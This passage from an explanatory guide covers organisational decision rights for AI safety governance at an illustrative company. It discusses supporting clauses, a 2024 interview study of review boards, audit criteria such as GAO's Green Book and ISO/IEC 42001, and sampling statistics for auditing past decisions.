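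A product manager who ignores a duty set out in the Safety Committee's charter has broken no rule that applies to him. If the safety policy contains the same duty, and employment contracts require staff to follow that policy, his manager can discipline him. Duties for ordinary employees therefore belong in the policy, while the charter should cover rules that bind only the committee's members, such as how they vote.

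The questions also reveal a weakness that the matrix doesn't show. The row for starting a training run correctly has one A, but the right to make that decision rests on a memorandum between two department heads. If the head of research tires of the Training Review Group, he can withdraw from the memorandum and start the run. The chief executive should replace the memorandum with an order that binds both departments.

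### Clauses that keep the record working

Decision rights need some supporting rules, because people go on holiday, miss deadlines and disagree. Larkfield adds seven:

| Subject | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quorum | The Safety Committee may set a rating only when at least six of its nine members take part, including one from security and one from legal. |
| Deputies | Every holder of a decision right has a deputy, whom the annex names. The deputy may use the right only while the holder is absent or the post is vacant. |
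| Deadlines | The Safety Officer answers a request within ten working days. If she does not, the request goes to the Board Risk Committee. Silence never counts as approval. |
| Dissent | Any member may file a written objection before a decision takes effect. The secretary sends it to the Board Risk Committee the same day. |
| Conflicts of interest | Nobody may decide or vote on a model if their pay depends on its launch date. Their deputy acts instead, if free of the same conflict. |
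| Expiry | This document expires after two years. Rights to approve end on that date. Rights to refuse and to pause continue until a new document replaces them. |
| Precedence | A board resolution prevails over the safety policy, the policy over a charter, and a charter over a memorandum. Between documents of equal rank, the stricter rule applies until the Board Risk Committee settles the conflict. |

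Little research exists on which of these details work. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. The interviews took place between July and September 2023, before the EU had agreed its AI Act, so the study describes early practice. Eight of the 17 had a review board at work, including everyone in health or at a financial company.

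Three of the eight boards had no power to decide. Of the other five, one decided by majority, one by unanimous vote, one through its co-chairs and two by consensus. Five boards relied on volunteers, and three made membership part of certain jobs. All three boards with required membership could decide, but only two of the five volunteer boards could. This pattern is suggestive, though eight boards are far too few to establish a cause. Still, it would make sense for an organisation that gives a board the power to decide to also give its members time for the work.

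The interviews are relevant to several of Larkfield's clauses, including the quorum. With a quorum of five and a simple majority, three of the nine members could set a rating, while a quorum of six would require four. The boards in the study show alternatives such as unanimity, which lets one absent-minded or stubborn member hold up every decision.

Four interviewees worked where one person could approve an algorithm. They valued the speed and the clear responsibility, but the study lists overwork, conflicts of interest and disruption when that person leaves. When the chief AI officer at Veterans Affairs left, his successor had no record of an informal partnership to look up. The clause on deputies covers a sudden departure, and the clause on conflicts covers the Safety Officer as well as the committee.

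The ten-day deadline may be too simple. One interviewee in finance said approval was almost instant for low-risk models and took two weeks to a month for complex ones. In health care, approval could take over a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks. Larkfield could reasonably set two days for a minor update and 30 for a new model.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective approaches, but they base this on interviewees' opinions and did not measure outcomes. They also chose to interview technical staff rather than executives, who might have described the same boards differently. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees named the tension between profit and responsible practice as an obstacle, and six named enforcement, particularly where the board could not refuse anything.

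If the expiry clause ended every right in the document, Larkfield could release models without a review the day after its policy lapsed. Ending only the rights to approve gives the people who want releases a strong reason to renew the document on time.

### What auditors measure the record against

An auditor needs criteria that management accepted before the audit began. GAO publishes two sets. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, replaced a 2014 edition and took effect with the 2026 fiscal year. Federal executive agencies must follow it, and companies may adopt it. GAO's June 2021 AI framework is guidance.

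The other two come from standards bodies. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and checks through which an organisation governs its AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI risk framework. All four bear on who does what:

| Criteria | Force | What they ask about roles |
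|---|---|---|
| Green Book | Binding on federal executive agencies | Assign responsibility, delegate only the authority that the objectives require, and document the controls |
| GAO's AI framework | Guidance | Define roles and delegated authority for an AI system, from design to monitoring |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; outside bodies can certify compliance | Settle roles, responsibilities and authorities; run an internal audit programme |
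| NIST's AI risk framework | Voluntary | Document roles and lines of communication, and make them clear to staff |

GAO's Green Book is the most useful of these for testing a record because it explains how to judge whether a control works. It calls for documents that tell staff the who, what, when, where and why of each control. It also states that senior people remain accountable for tasks they delegate, so Larkfield's Safety Officer is still responsible for what her deputy signs.

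ISO/IEC 42001 is broader. According to the contents list from Standards Australia (2023), clause 5.3 covers roles, responsibilities and authorities, and clause 9.2 covers internal audit. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls under nine objectives in an annex. If Larkfield were certified, the certificate would show that an assessor had found its management system in order. It would not show that any Larkfield model is safe, a distinction that *CEDAR-42001* (2026) draws firmly, or that Larkfield complies with the EU's AI Act. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the legal presumption of compliance will attach to separate European standards, which committees are still drafting.

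The rule of one accountable holder per decision comes from the responsibility matrix. Larkfield's auditor should therefore get the Board Risk Committee to adopt it in writing as an audit criterion. Otherwise a manager who dislikes a finding can reply that the decision was always meant to have two holders.

### Testing the design

The Green Book separates three questions: whether a control is well designed, whether the organisation has put it into operation, and whether it has worked over time. A badly designed control cannot work, so the auditor starts with the design. Ten rows are few enough to check them all:

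- Does the row have exactly one A, with a signed and current document behind it?
- Did the signatory have authority over everyone whom the clause binds?
- Would two employees agree on when the decision is needed?
- Is there a deputy, a deadline and a route for disputes?

In the original eight rows, the first question reveals the two overlaps and the gap, and the second reveals the weak memorandum on training runs.

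Missing rows are harder to find, because the matrix cannot show a decision that nobody listed. The auditor needs other evidence. Suppose she reads a year of file-transfer logs and finds that an engineer sent a copy of a model to an outside contractor. No row covers that decision, so she has found another gap. Inspectors at Veterans Affairs similarly learned from a prompt-sharing site, not from the list of approved uses, how staff were using chat tools.

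She also has to check that people know the rules. A simple way is to ask ten engineers whom they would call at two in the morning to pause a model. If four of them name the head of product, Larkfield has written the clause but not yet put it into practice.

### Testing past decisions

A year later, the auditor checks whether Larkfield's decisions followed the record. Suppose the company made about 400 decisions under the ten rows. She builds her own list of them from training schedules, access logs, launch announcements and incident tickets, then picks 30 at random. She should not sample from the register of approvals, because it omits any decision that nobody submitted for approval.

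For each decision, she looks for the signature, checks that the signer had the authority on that day, and compares the time of the approval with the time of the action. She also checks that the record contains the evidence and any objections. She writes down beforehand what will count as an exception, so that nobody can argue afterwards that a late signature was close enough.

Suppose she finds no exceptions. That doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If a share *p* of all decisions broke the rules, the chance that 30 random decisions would all be clean is (1 − *p*)^30. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

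*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

So a clean sample of 30 is compatible with nearly one decision in ten going wrong. She would need 59 clean decisions to bring the limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

Now suppose she finds four exceptions. The rate in the sample is 4/30, or about 13%, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 31%. At the lower end, a sample of 30 would contain four or more exceptions only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end it would contain four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. She can report with some confidence that the problem is real, but she can't tell whether it affects one decision in 25 or nearly one in three.

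These figures describe the decisions as a whole and are of little use for judging any single row. Thirty decisions over ten rows make three per row, and three clean decisions are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Larkfield may release only six models a year and accept two or three high risks, so the auditor should examine all of these and sample only the routine decisions. The formula also assumes a large total. If Larkfield had made only 60 decisions, a clean sample of 30 would be compatible with at most four bad ones among the 60, or 6.7%.

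The date of each decision also matters, because GAO calls for separate evaluations when an organisation used substantially different controls during the year. If Larkfield adopted its repaired clauses in July, 15 decisions might fall under the old text and 15 under the new one. Even if the auditor found no failures under the new text, its failure rate could still be as high as about 18%.

A rate also treats all exceptions as equal, and Larkfield's four are not:

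| What the auditor found | What went wrong | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The Training Review Group approved a run two days after it began | The control came too late | Scheduling software that will not start a run without an approval |
| A deputy approved a hazardous test, but the annex named no deputy for that right | The signatory had no authority | Complete the annex and check it every quarter |
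| The Safety Officer approved a model for 20 engineers, and 45 used it | Nobody enforced the limit | Access permissions that follow the approval automatically |
| An incident record omits an objection sent by email | The evidence was incomplete | A field for objections that nobody can skip |

Under the Green Book, the seriousness of a deficiency depends on its likely effect, its likelihood and its nature. The 25 unapproved engineers are probably the worst finding, since they could have done almost anything with an untested model. The missing deputy is also a deficiency, even if it looks like a formality, because the Green Book counts a control as deficient when the person who performs it lacks the authority. If the annex had no place for a deputy, the design would be at fault, and correcting one signature would not fix it. GAO also gives priority to controls that prevent an error over those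 that detect it later, which favours the two repairs that rely on software.

Even if all 30 decisions comply, the reviews could still be useless. The people Hadley and colleagues interviewed had trouble measuring whether reviews were useful. They counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, or pointed to the absence of public failures, and none could give a threshold for success. A better measure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, which Rosenbacke and colleagues favour.

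Larkfield's auditor can add that count to her checklist. If review changed none of the 30 decisions, the true share of decisions it changes could still be as high as 9.5%, by the same formula. A low count could also mean that the proposals were good. To check, she could have an outside specialist review five of the approved models without seeing the original decisions. If the specialist would have refused two of them, the committee has probably been approving whatever it receives.

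She sends her report to the Board Risk Committee. But if its directors took three months to answer a request, or accepted a high risk without recording their votes, she sends that finding to the full board instead.
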